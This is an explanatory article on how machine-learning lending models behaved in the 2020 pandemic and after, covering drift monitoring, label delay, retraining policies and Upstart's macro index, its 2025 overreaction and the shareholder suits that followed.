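Results from personal loans are less bleak. In *Did fintech loans default more during the Covid-19 pandemic?*, Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein found that a rating system based on alternative data and machine learning could still separate safer from riskier loans in data that included the pandemic. This is evidence only about ranking, and payment pauses hid some of the defaults that would have tested calibration. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study by Bao and Huang, which found that fintech lenders in China expanded personal lending more than banks did during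 the pandemic. The fintech loans had previously performed about as well as the banks' loans, but then performed poorly. Those lenders might have done better to stop lending.

### Why did banks keep lending?

A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that banks approved the same share of small-business applications in the first quarter of 2020 as before, and lent more than they had a year earlier. January and February came before the crisis, so the quarterly figures would understate any fall in March. About a fifth of the banks also reported that businesses were drawing more on existing credit lines, which a bank can fund without making a new lending decision. Banks and fintech lenders did differ, but probably by less than the survey suggests.

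Ben-David and colleagues emphasise soft information in their summary of the 2025 article. A loan officer who knows a restaurant owner can ask whether she has switched to takeaway and how long her savings will last, while a model can use the answers only once they show up in her bank statements. Deposits are an equally simple explanation. Savers tend to move money into banks during a crisis, so banks have more to lend just as fintech lenders' funding dries up. Many bank loans are also backed by collateral.

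Monthly figures from another loan platform, Biz2Credit, help to separate these explanations. Between March 2019 and March 2020, approval rates fell by 44% at large banks (from 27.3% to 15.4%), by 21% at small banks (from 49.4% to 38.9%), and by 47% at alternative lenders (from 57.3% to 30.4%). Large banks have plenty of deposits but rely more on hard information, while small banks know more of their customers personally. If deposits explained everything, approval rates should have fallen no further at large banks than at small ones. The figures therefore give some support to the explanation based on soft information, but they come from a sample of 1,000 applications that may not be representative.

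Banks and fintech lenders also had different customers. Many fintech borrowers had credit scores too low for a bank loan, and supervisors discourage banks from lending to such borrowers. Banks that kept lending to established firms were therefore not necessarily better at judging the businesses that fintech lenders turned away. Testing that would require comparing how banks and fintech lenders judged the same applicants, which neither survey does.

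### Would lenders that share a model stop together?

The withdrawal spread well beyond one marketplace. Seven large online providers of personal loans made 46.9% fewer loans in the last week of March than in an average week of January and February. According to an industry report cited by Ben-David and colleagues, only six of 16 fintech lenders to small businesses were still operating in the third quarter of 2020. But there is no evidence that a shared model caused this. The lenders made separate decisions and left on different days. The same shock, similar data and, for many, similar sources of funding were enough to make them retreat within weeks of each other.

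A shared model could make the retreat faster and more complete. Suppose each of five lenders has a 20% chance of suspending its model in a bad month. If the suspensions are independent, the chance that all five stop together is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same model and suspend it for the same reason, the chance is 20%. Real lenders fall between these cases, because a recession affects them all even if their models differ. Upstart's partner banks, which share one underwriting model, are closer to the second case, although each sets its own lending limits and has its own funding.

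The Bank of England's *Financial stability in focus: artificial intelligence in the financial system* describes a hypothetical version of this danger. Weaknesses common to many firms' models could lead those firms to misprice credit, and some households or businesses could lose access to services.

There is little evidence on how much lenders have in common. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, published a case study of financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. The study considered how concentrated the suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the Board also told the G20 that authorities were at an "early stage" of tracking AI risks, and that a lack of data made it particularly hard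 to monitor shared suppliers and correlated behaviour.

Official work in 2026 has not filled this gap for lending. The Bank of England is running scenario analyses and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). But the simulations Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden described in a letter, covered by PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, concern AI agents trading in financial markets that might all sell at once, and do not model banks refusing loans. In June the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 sound practices for firms that use AI, including performance management and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Such practices might help each lender catch its own errors, but a lender can't see from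 its own records how many competitors rely on the same supplier.

Cyber risk has since become a more prominent concern. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reported that the Bank's July stability report warned of a significant increase in cyber and operational risks from advances in AI. In August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged financial firms to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient. An attack on a shared scoring service could halt many lenders on the same day, even if the model's predictions were still accurate. Unlike in March 2020, an applicant refused by one lender might then find the others closed for the same reason, unless those lenders had a fallback ready.

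## How can a lender tell in time that its model has gone wrong?

When online lenders shut down in March 2020, they had no repayment records from the pandemic to show whether their models still worked. Lenders always face a milder version of this problem because they must wait to learn whether a loan will be repaid (label delay), so their most recent complete records describe older loans.

A common definition of default is falling 90 days behind within 12 months of getting the loan. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a model built on this definition is out of date on its first day. If a lender trains the model in January 2025, the latest loans with full records date from January 2024. If borrowers' behaviour changes in January 2025, the first loans the model approves won't have full records until January 2026, and the lender will have repeated the same mistake for another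 year. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months.

Using only recent loans that have already ended shortens the wait but biases the sample. Six months after a lender makes a batch of three-year loans, the only ones that have ended are those that defaulted quickly or were repaid early. *PaMIR*, a collection of public credit datasets (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), describes this bias in a well-known test that trains models on loans made before 2016 and tests them on loans from 2016. The test also leaves no gap between the two periods, so the training data include outcomes that no lender could have known at the start of 2016.

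### The applicants who leave no record

A lender finds out that it wrongly approved a borrower when she defaults, but its loan records can't show that it wrongly refused someone who would have repaid. The toy lender from earlier earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 650 on a default. If its model puts a group's default rate at 15% when the true rate is 8%, the lender refuses the whole group and forgoes an expected profit of 40 per applicant. This error doesn't raise its recorded loan losses, and the lender gets no repayment data from the group that could correct the next model it trains.

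One remedy is reject inference, which assigns likely outcomes to rejected applicants and adds them to the training data. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) reported that a new version of the technique beat earlier ones, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found only modest potential in reject inference. In the 2024 paper, correcting how a lender evaluates its model helped more, and raised profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

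Both remedies still only estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, because nobody observed it. A lender can measure this directly by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If their true default rate is 20%, the toy lender loses 50 per loan on average, so 500 test loans would cost it about 25,000.

### What the applicants can reveal

Lenders can watch their applicants without waiting for repayments. The usual tool is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts applicants into score bands and compares each band's share today (actual) with its share when the lender built the model (expected):

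PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose 20% of applicants used to fall into the riskiest band, 50% into the middle band and 30% into the safest, and the shares are now 30%, 50% and 20%. The riskiest band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.0405, the safest contributes the same amount, and the middle band contributes nothing, for a total of 0.081. By custom, a value below 0.1 needs no action and a value above 0.2 indicates a significant shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes such thresholds as the most common form of monitoring in financial services.

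So this shift raises no warning, even though it would raise the average default rate from 6.6% to 7.9% if the rates in the three bands are 15%, 6% and 2%. The index also doesn't show whether applicants became riskier or safer, since it would be 0.081 again if the shares moved back.

Small bands can also distort the index. A band that shrinks from 2% of applicants to 0.02% adds 0.091 by itself, more than the whole shift above. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes treating the index as a statistical test with known error rates instead of using fixed thresholds. This would reduce false alarms from small bands but would not help with the index's main weakness.

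The index can miss concept drift. Suppose the shares stay at 20%, 50% and 30% while every default rate doubles. Each actual share still equals its expected share, so the index is zero, even though the average default rate has risen from 6.6% to 13.2%. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the realistic example of a scorecard for collecting overdue debts, which can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make people less able to pay.

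Solozobov tested four measures of this kind on 1.37 million loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The measures tracked the scores, the applicants' data and the confidence of the model's predictions. None of the four moved when Solozobov altered only the outcomes, which was inevitable because none of them uses outcomes. Ordinary changes among applicants over the 11 years, however, eventually pushed the combined alarm to its maximum. A lender that keeps comparing today's applicants with a fixed starting point may therefore get constant alarms about harmless changes and none about a harmful one.

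*CredWise* (2026) gives an example of an alarm that is hard to interpret, also from LendingClub. Measured against 2007–2016, the index for revolving utilisation (the share of their credit limits that people are using) rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018. *CredWise* notes that this rise does not establish that the model had become worse.

### What the repayments can reveal

Once repayments come in, a lender can test the ranking with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. At each score, from the riskiest to the safest, the lender compares the share of all defaulters found so far with the share of all repayers found so far. The KS is the largest gap between the two shares, and a useless score would have a KS of zero. In the three-band example, the riskiest band holds 45% of the defaulters and 18% of the repayers, which gives a KS of 27 points.

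The table compares the two changes described above. It assumes that the model's predictions were right to begin with.

| Measure | When the lender knows it | Riskier mix of applicants | Every default rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | At once | 0.081 | 0 |
| KS statistic | After 12 months | Rises from 27 to 29 | Rises from 27 to 29 |
| Actual minus predicted default rate | After 12 months | 0 | 6.6 points |

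The KS statistic improves slightly in both cases, even the one where the lender is losing far more money than it expected. Only the calibration test in the last row distinguishes the two cases.

The KS statistic can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026) proposes ruling out other causes in order. The lender first redraws its samples many times to check whether chance could explain the fall. It then reweights the old loans to match today's mix of products, and after that today's mix of applicants. If the reweighted old loans still give a much higher KS than the new ones, the model itself is the likely cause.

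In one of Wang's simulations, two products swapped their shares of the business, from 70:30 to 30:70, and the KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8% although the model ranked borrowers within each product as well as before. In another, the model itself got worse, and the KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting explained none of that drop. These results show that the arithmetic works on data designed to suit it, but Wang, a model validator at Citigroup, did not try the method on real loans.

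Calibration tests can miss a real change in risk because the number of defaults varies by chance. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 5% probability of default, the number of defaults will usually fall between about 37 and 63, so a lender with 1,000 borrowers could easily miss a rise to 6%. In a recession borrowers default together, which widens the range further.

The test is very informative when there are enough loans. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on LendingClub loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. Like the Chinese fintech study, they used the AUC to measure how well the models ranked loans by risk. A gradient-boosting model scored 65.2% on 2013 loans left out of its training and 65.9% on the 2016 loans. But the default rate had risen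 from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' predictions for 2016 were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average.

Adding one constant to every borrower's *z*, the weighted sum behind a logistic score, cut that error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. The constant needed is about 0.5. In the invented scorecard, adding 0.5 would raise a prediction of 4.7% to 7.6%, and one of 10% to 15.4%, without changing anyone's rank. New models trained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers only about one point better than the old ones.

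This suggests that the lender needed recalibration more than a new model. However, the researchers calculated the constant from the 2016 outcomes, which a lender in 2016 did not have. The data also include only loans that had already ended, so early defaults may account for some of the apparent rise. Shoeibi and colleagues also planted artificial changes in the data to test whether their checks would detect them. Only the largest change, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, produced a clear response, and not in every model, so the checks could have missed smaller changes.

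### Early payments as a compromise

A lender that cannot wait 12 months can look at the first few payments. In one dataset that Amed and colleagues used, from an Indian motorcycle and scooter lender, a borrower is labelled bad if she is 30 days overdue within three months. This gives a warning nine months sooner than the usual 12-month definition. It works best for fraud and sudden shocks, which show up in the first instalments. It misses borrowers who make six payments and then lose their jobs, and it helps only while early lateness still predicts later default.

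*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how much it matters to learn outcomes quickly, although it concerns mental-health treatment, not lending. In the simulation, the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no monitor of the inputs gave a reliable signal. A detector that tracked errors detected the decline soon after it began if outcomes were available immediately, but with realistic delays of months or years, it did not detect the decline before the simulation ended.

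### When the repayment records are wrong

All of these tests assume that recorded repayment problems are real and that real ones are recorded. That assumption failed in 2020. US unemployment reached 14.7% that April, but lenders were granting forbearance, which let borrowers pause or reduce payments without being recorded as delinquent. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) describes how this held down recorded delinquencies. Lockdowns also gave people less to spend money on, so they used less of their available credit and their credit scores rose during a period of distress.

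A lender that trusted its monitors during the pandemic would have drawn the wrong conclusions, because new applicants had better scores, early payments showed few problems, and a calibration test could even make the model look too pessimistic. But pandemic relief did not hide the damage everywhere. Breeden cites research by Bose and colleagues in which the probability of default on marketplace loans rose from 5.6% before the pandemic to 7.9% during it.

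The distorted records later became training data. Most lenders either left out 2020 and 2021 or included them without adjustment, and the people who check models disagreed about which was right. Breeden, who works for Deep Future Analytics, proposes a four-step correction based on age-period-cohort analysis, a method from epidemiology and demography.

1. Give each loan one row per month until it defaults or ends. Default here means the first time the borrower is 60 days overdue.
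2. Split the log-odds of default, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), into three parts: F(*a*) + G(*v*) + H(*t*). F depends on the loan's age *a*, G on its vintage *v* (the date the lender made it), and H on the calendar date *t*. H captures whatever affected all borrowers at that time, including unemployment, government payments and forbearance.
3. Decide where long-run trends belong. Since *t* = *a* + *v*, adding 0.01*t* to H and subtracting 0.01*a* from F and 0.01*v* from G changes no prediction, so the data cannot settle the matter. Breeden assumes that H has no long-run trend.
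4. Keep F and H fixed and fit the credit score to what remains: log-odds = F(*a*) + H(*t*) + Σ *c*ⱼ*s*ⱼ. Each *s* is a fact about the borrower, such as her loan-to-value ratio, and each *c* is its weight.

The third step needs a long history of data. *Stabilizing machine learning models with Age-Period-Cohort inputs for scoring and stress testing* (Breeden and Leonova, 2023) explains that a few years of data usually cover only an upswing or a downswing, so the assumption of no trend would be wrong. The fourth step makes the correction. If forbearance halves recorded defaults in some month, H falls for that month, and the model does not attribute the drop to the borrowers' own characteristics.

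### Did the correction work?

Breeden tested it on 30-year mortgages from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy American home loans. Each score learned from loans in one period and then ranked loans in others. The measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On Fannie Mae loans from 2020–21, the corrected scores averaged 0.28 higher, and in calm periods they were about the same. These are some of the logistic-regression results from Breeden's working version of March 2025:

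| Trained on | Tested on | Gini without correction | Gini with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 2018–19 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2016–17 | 2020–21 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 2018–19 | 2022–23 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 2020–21 | 2022–23 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

On Freddie Mac loans, which were not used in training, the score improved from 0.41 for 2016–17 to 0.64 for 2020–21. Gradient-boosted trees showed the same pattern.

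Much of the gain may come simply from the tests' use of the actual value of H for every month, which no lender knows in advance. Breeden argues that H cannot affect the ranking because it shifts all borrowers equally at any one time. That is true within a single month, but each test period covers two years. If 1% of borrowers default in one month and 5% in another, a model with the right H will rank everyone in the second month as riskier and get a better Gini, without any new information about which borrowers are bad risks. Breeden's own explanation is that the correction separates the quality of borrowers from the effect of good times. But the score trained on 2016–17 gained as much as the others, even though its training data included no pandemic months.

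The last two rows of the table show the effect of retraining on distorted outcomes. A lender in 2022 would have ranked its new borrowers better with a score from 2018–19 than with one from 2020–21. The correction did not reverse this. The loss is modest, but the Gini measures only ranking, and distorted outcomes can do more harm to calibration. If forbearance hides half of all defaults, a retrained model will predict a 5% default rate for borrowers whose true rate is 10%. This is the same error as in the first toy example, and the lender would not see it until the forbearance ended.

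### When should a lender retrain?

*When to Retrain* (2026), which covers prediction systems in general, says that many companies retrain their models on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence that anything smarter works better. It also notes a second delay, since the old model keeps making decisions while the company prepares the new one.

Amed and colleagues tested frequent retraining as a contest. In each round, several new models compete with the one in use, and the winner on the latest loans with known outcomes makes the next decisions, under human oversight. Some challengers train on all past loans and others only on a recent window. If the researchers left the original model alone, its AUC fell by 4% on LendingClub loans, 7% on US small-business loans and 16% on the Indian vehicle loans. After 12 rounds, the contest had an AUC of 70.1% on LendingClub loans, against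 67.9% for the original model, and 94.8% against 88.9% on the small-business loans. (The published results for the vehicle loans contradict each other.)

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared four policies on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. All four started with a model trained on loans from before 2010 and predicted defaults for each year from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

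| Policy | Updates over nine years | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | None | 60.8% | 3.5 points |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 recalibrations | 60.8% | 2.6 points |
| Retrain every year | 9 retrainings | 66.1% | 2.5 points |
| Update after a large shift | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 64.1% | 3.2 points |

Rahman and Tabassum found that a single well-timed retraining improved ranking more than half as much as nine retrainings did. The selective policy performed most steadily from year to year, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers chose its thresholds using data from all nine years. Yearly recalibration reduced the average error but made performance less steady, perhaps because each adjustment followed the peculiarities of a single year.

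The larger problem is that the study treats each year's outcomes as known when the next year begins. Its 2015 model could learn from defaults on loans made in December 2014. If the study had allowed a realistic delay before outcomes were known, every policy that updates the model would have to use older loans, and the advantage of frequent updates would probably shrink. Amed and colleagues allowed time for outcomes to arrive, so their smaller gain on LendingClub loans is the more believable guide to what retraining can achieve.

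Much of this recent evidence comes from one lender, LendingClub. Solozobov, *CredWise*, Shoeibi and colleagues, and Rahman and Tabassum all used its public records, as did Amed and colleagues for one of their three datasets. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across five separate lenders would be. Liashkov and colleagues have gathered 19 public datasets to broaden the evidence, but three of those are also labelled LendingClub. The LendingClub loans in these retraining studies date from 2018 or earlier, so they cannot show which policy would have coped best with the forbearance of 2020.

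## Can a lending model adjust itself to the economy?

A lender that recalibrates once a year, as in Rahman and Tabassum's test, can misprice loans for months before the next correction. Upstart corrects its model much more often. It uses recent payments to estimate how much the economy is adding to defaults, then raises or lowers its predictions for new applicants accordingly. Investors have sued the company at least twice over the results, first claiming that the model could not handle a worsening economy and later that it had overreacted to one.

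### The loans of 2021

Upstart estimates that the economy began to push defaults above their normal level in February 2022 and was still doing so in December 2026. The effect peaked in January 2024, at 68% above normal, according to figures Upstart (2026) released in July. Many people who borrowed in 2021 therefore had to repay in much worse economic conditions than when the model priced their loans.

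In the toy example from the start, an applicant with a 10% probability of default pays 20% interest. If the default rate rises to 16.8% after she signs, the lender loses 0.2% on average instead of earning 8%. This exaggerates the loss, because it applies the peak default rate to the whole loan. But recalibration could not have prevented the loss, because it changes only the terms of new loans.

Higher interest rates also make lending harder because investors want a higher return from consumer loans when safer investments pay more. Suppose the target return in the toy example rises from 8% to 12% while every default rate rises by 49%. The lender can then approve only applicants whose probability of default in a normal economy is below 11.8%, down from 20.6%.

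Investors sued Upstart over this second problem in May 2022. They claimed that Upstart had failed to disclose that its model could not adequately account for how rising interest rates affect what buyers would pay for loans, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lending Platform Upstart Hit With Investor Suit on Stock Drop* (2022). They also alleged that Upstart was reasonably likely to have to fund loans itself. A related case in Ohio covered people who bought Upstart securities between March 2021 and May 2022, according to Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Shareholder Alert* (2022). The court dismissed part of that case in September 2023 and let the rest proceed, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. The ruling means that the remaining claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true, but it does not establish that they are.

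Upstart's accounts are better evidence of how its loans performed. In the first nine months of 2024, just after the peak, Upstart earned $144.9 million in interest on loans it held itself. Write-downs and other changes in value cost it $130.5 million, and interest on its own borrowing cost another $33 million, so it lost $18.6 million on those loans. In the same months of 2025 it earned almost as much interest, but the changes in value cost only $56.8 million and it made $63 million, according to results Upstart (2025) published that November. These figures don't isolate the loans made in 2021, because they mix loans of several kinds and ages, and because a loan's value also depends on what buyers will pay for it.

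### What a reading of 1.49 means

The Upstart Macro Index expresses the economy's effect on defaults as a multiple of a fixed baseline. The reading of 3 December 2026 was 1.49, so Upstart estimated that economic conditions were causing 49% more defaults than its baseline economy would. A month earlier the reading was 1.53.

Upstart's underwriting model needs an estimate of current economic conditions, and the published index closely approximates that estimate. Investors, who bear most of the losses on Upstart's loans, can use the index to see what conditions the model assumes. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, told analysts in November 2025 that making proper adjustments was "kind of the whole reason" for the index, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

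Upstart shortens the label delay by using payments on existing loans, including loans with years left to run. The reading of 8 July 2026, for example, drew on payments up to 2 July and began to affect new loans at about the time of its release. Until then, Upstart had named each reading after the month the payments were due and revised it weekly as more data came in. It now revises a published reading only if it finds an error or makes a major upgrade to the method. It also relabelled and revised the older readings to fit the new system, so the peak of 1.68 may not be exactly the value assumed in the model in January 2024.

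A payment-based index can pick up trouble that ordinary economic statistics miss. Sanjay Datta, Upstart's finance chief, said on the 2025 call that the labour market had been at full employment since the lockdowns. The index was above 1.0 for most of that time, but a lender that watched only unemployment would have seen little reason to tighten its lending.

But the lender's own mistakes may also show up in such an index as changes in the economy. As with Breeden's correction, the data alone cannot show what caused a long-run trend. If the lender slowly attracts worse borrowers and its model does not detect their higher risk, the extra defaults can look like the effect of a bad economy. Recalibration would then raise the price of loans for everyone, including borrowers who are as safe as before.

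### From the index to a price

The toy example shows how an index reading can change both prices and approvals. It multiplies every applicant's baseline probability of default by the index, while keeping the target return at 8% and the maximum APR at 35.99%.

| Index | Applicant with a 10% baseline: adjusted probability | Her interest rate | Highest baseline probability the lender accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
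| 1.00 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| 1.49 (December 2026) | 14.9% | 26.9% | 13.8% |
| 1.53 (November 2026) | 15.3% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| 1.68 (January 2024) | 16.8% | 29.8% | 12.3% |

At the peak, an applicant with a baseline probability of 13% would not get a loan at any price the lender allows, but in December 2026 she would get one with the same record.

Upstart's published index simplifies a set of models that Upstart uses most fully for personal loans, and the adjustment differs between groups of borrowers. In November 2025 Datta put the reading for subprime borrowers at about 1.2 or 1.3, and said it was "quite a bit higher" for people with credit scores in the low to mid 700s. The default rate for people with good scores can still be lower, because the reading multiplies each group's normal rate. For example, if the normal rates are 4% for people with good scores and 15% for subprime borrowers,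 readings of 1.8 and 1.25 respectively produce default rates of 7.2% and 18.8%.

Upstart also warns that the index does not predict future economic conditions. The model prices a five-year loan using an estimate of today's risk, so a recession next year would hit loans made this year much as the worsening after February 2022 hit loans made in 2021.

### The summer of 2025

In May 2025 Upstart launched Model 22, a new version of its underwriting model. The conversion rate, the number of loans divided by the number of genuine rate requests, rose from 19% in the first quarter to almost 24% in the second. On 5 August the company raised its forecast for the year.

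During the third quarter, the index rose by almost 0.2 points, and the model approved fewer people, charged higher rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. Applications grew by over 30%, to more than two million, but the conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Upstart made 428,056 loans, compared with the roughly 497,000 it would have made from the same applications at the second quarter's conversion rate.

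Girouard called the model's caution "pretty much the dominant driver" of the fall in Upstart's conversion rate, but two other changes contributed. Upstart had begun to count requests for home loans in the rate, which explains less than half a point of the fall, and its marketing had reached people who were less likely to qualify.

Fee revenue was $259 million, about 6% less than Upstart had planned. The plan itself may have contributed to the shortfall, since Datta said the fourth-quarter forecast "once again" assumed a stable index. If the index rises instead, the company will miss its target even if the model is right to tighten.

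The model also tightened because borrowers were repaying faster. A loan that ends early earns less interest to cover the losses on other loans, so the model charged more in the short run. But Datta thought faster repayment was probably a sign of healthier borrowers and would mean fewer defaults over time.

Girouard described these events on the same call, saying both that the system was behaving exactly as designed and that it was "maybe overreacting". Both can be true, because a system designed to respond quickly will sometimes respond to a false alarm. Paul Gu, then the technology chief and now chief executive, went further than Girouard was willing to, saying that with hindsight one could call it "a bit of a false negative", meaning that the model had turned away or put off good borrowers.

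John Hecht of the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). An analyst on the call pointed out that two of Upstart's competitors, LendingClub and SoFi, had reported strong lending growth. That is some evidence that Upstart's model overreacted, though it would be weaker evidence if the competitors' loans later went bad.

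Management pointed to Upstart's "exceptional" credit performance, but this can't show whether the model was overcautious. If the model overestimated defaults that summer, the loans it did make would also perform better than predicted.

### Reacting to noise or missing a real change

Suppose a lender's index stands at 1.40 and the next month's payments suggest 1.60. The jump may be a chance error that disappears the following month, or a lasting rise in risk. A fast model adopts each new reading in full. A slow model moves only a quarter of the way towards it:

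new estimate = old estimate + 0.25 × (latest reading − old estimate)

| Month | Chance error: fast model | Chance error: slow model | Lasting rise: fast model | Lasting rise: slow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.54 |

In the first month, payments look the same in both cases, so neither the model nor a manager can use them to distinguish the two.

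If the jump was an error, the fast model charges 28.6% interest for a month to the applicant with a 10% baseline probability, when the right rate was 25.6%. It also refuses everyone with a baseline probability between 12.9% and 14.7%. The slow model charges her 26.3%. If the rise is real, that rate is too low, and the lender earns about 6.1% on the loan instead of 8%. After four months, the lender still earns less than its target.

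Girouard preferred a model that overreacts to one that underreacts, because the overreaction had reversed itself. But in the earlier break-even example, the two errors cost a lender the same amount. Refusing a borrower whose default rate is five points below break-even forgoes an expected profit of 37.5, and approving one whose rate is five points above it creates an expected loss of 37.5. A better argument for his preference is that the two errors hurt different people. Excess caution reduces Upstart's fees and denies good borrowers loans, while a late reaction mostly hurts the investors who bought the loans. Upstart needs those investors to keep buying, so it has good reason to fear a late reaction more.

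### Can the noise be reduced?

Gu attributed part of the overreaction to sampling error. Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the American population, and the samples for particular groups, such as federal employees or service workers, are smaller still. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 borrowers, of whom 1% normally default each month, the number of defaults will usually fall between 80 and 120 by chance, so the group's estimated risk can easily be 20% too high or too low. With a million borrowers, the same margin is only 2%. Analyzing a group separately can reveal a problem sooner, but it will also produce more false alarms.

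Upstart said it had found ways to halve this measurement error, and expected them to cut unwanted monthly swings in conversion by about 50%. Most of the improvement must have come from a change of method, because more data could not have contributed much. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data, and Upstart's stock of recorded repayments had grown only from 91 million to 98 million during the quarter. A lender can average over more months, which makes the model slower to respond, or use data from similar groups to estimate each one, which makes it less exact about each group. Gu did not explain which techniques Upstart used. Girouard expected the model to become "a little less responsive", which suggests that Upstart gave up some speed.

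Outsiders cannot easily check whether the change worked. The index moved little in late 2026, from 1.49 in October to 1.53 in November, according to Upstart (2026), and back to 1.49 in December. The steadier readings could come from a better method or from a steadier economy. The economy also continued to affect the business. Lending and fee revenue grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026, but Gu said in the results Upstart (2026) released in November that economic conditions were "putting pressure on our near-term outlook".

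### Following the model over human intuition

When the analyst asked about competitors, Girouard answered that "the model is always right" and that "we don't overrule the model". Datta said AI models were better suited than human intuition to a complex and changing environment. He called this an "inherent belief", and neither man compared the model's decisions with those made by people.

There is still a good case for the rule, because a model is of little use to a lender that overrules it whenever it reduces revenue. Managers who have promised investors a certain volume of loans are tempted to loosen standards when they fall behind, and a lender can always grow by accepting worse risks. Upstart missed its plan in the third quarter of 2025 but did not loosen its standards to make up the difference.

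Treating the model as always right is dangerous when people know something that has not yet reached the data, such as the restaurant closures of March 2020. Upstart's index uses payment data, and a borrower who lost her job yesterday may not miss a payment for weeks. A manager who follows this rule has no reason to act in the meantime.

Upstart's managers did not fully follow the rule. They judged that the model had been too responsive and changed how it calibrates itself. Gu said that "we were knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative early in the quarter. He may have meant that they intervened at the time, or only that they had earlier chosen to build a model that reacts quickly. Either way, they kept control by changing the model and did not override its individual decisions. This is slower, but it lets them test a correction before it affects thousands of loans.

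### The 2026 shareholder suit

On 7 April 2026 an investor, Anthony Dunn, sued Upstart and four of its executives in a federal court in California. In his *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), he alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic signals, that the executives knew or recklessly ignored this, and that they misled investors about the model's accuracy and the company's revenue forecasts. He wants to represent everyone who bought Upstart's securities between 14 May and 4 November 2025. The shares closed 9.7% lower the day after the company reported its third-quarter results.

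Dunn's case depends heavily on timing. Upstart raised its fee revenue forecast from $920 million to $990 million on 5 August, more than a third of the way through the quarter. In November it cut the forecast to $946 million, and Gu made his remark about "knowingly making a choice". If executives could see in July that conversion was falling, the August forecast is hard to defend. But the index rose during July and August, so they may have had only a few weeks of ambiguous data. Internal conversion figures from those weeks would be much better evidence than anything said on the call. Dunn also points out that three of the executives sold shares worth more than $15 million in total during the period. That alone proves little, because executives who are paid in shares often sell them.

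The complaint also blurs ranking and calibration. Upstart's claims for Model 22 were mainly about ranking, which it calls separation, while the overreaction was a problem of calibration. A model can get better at ranking even as its adjustment to the economy overshoots. Girouard said that "the system" was behaving as designed, and Dunn's lawyers added "Model 22" to the quotation in brackets. If the fault lay in a calibration method that Upstart also used with earlier models, the claim that Model 22 itself was less accurate than advertised is weaker, though investors could still have been misled about revenue.

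These remain allegations, and there is no known ruling on the merits. The case was before Judge James Donato in late July 2026, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (NASDAQ: UPST) Securities Fraud Class Action*.

### A bank of its own

Upstart is also trying to become a bank. In March 2026 it applied to the OCC for a national charter and to the FDIC for deposit insurance (PYMNTS, *Upstart Seeks Regulatory Blessing to Become a Bank*, 2026). The OCC gave conditional approval on 23 July, the same day it issued its first charter denial in years (Lucy, *Inside Upstart's journey to get a bank charter approval*, 2026). When Upstart announced the approval, it still needed the FDIC's approval and the Federal Reserve's permission to become a bank holding company (Upstart, 2026). In November the company was preparing to open the bank in early 2027, according to finanzen.at's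 *Upstart* (2026), an investor article and a weaker source than a filing.

Deposits would give Upstart steadier funding in a crisis. But the company expects outside investors and banks to keep buying the vast majority of loans, so it would still depend on their trust in the model.

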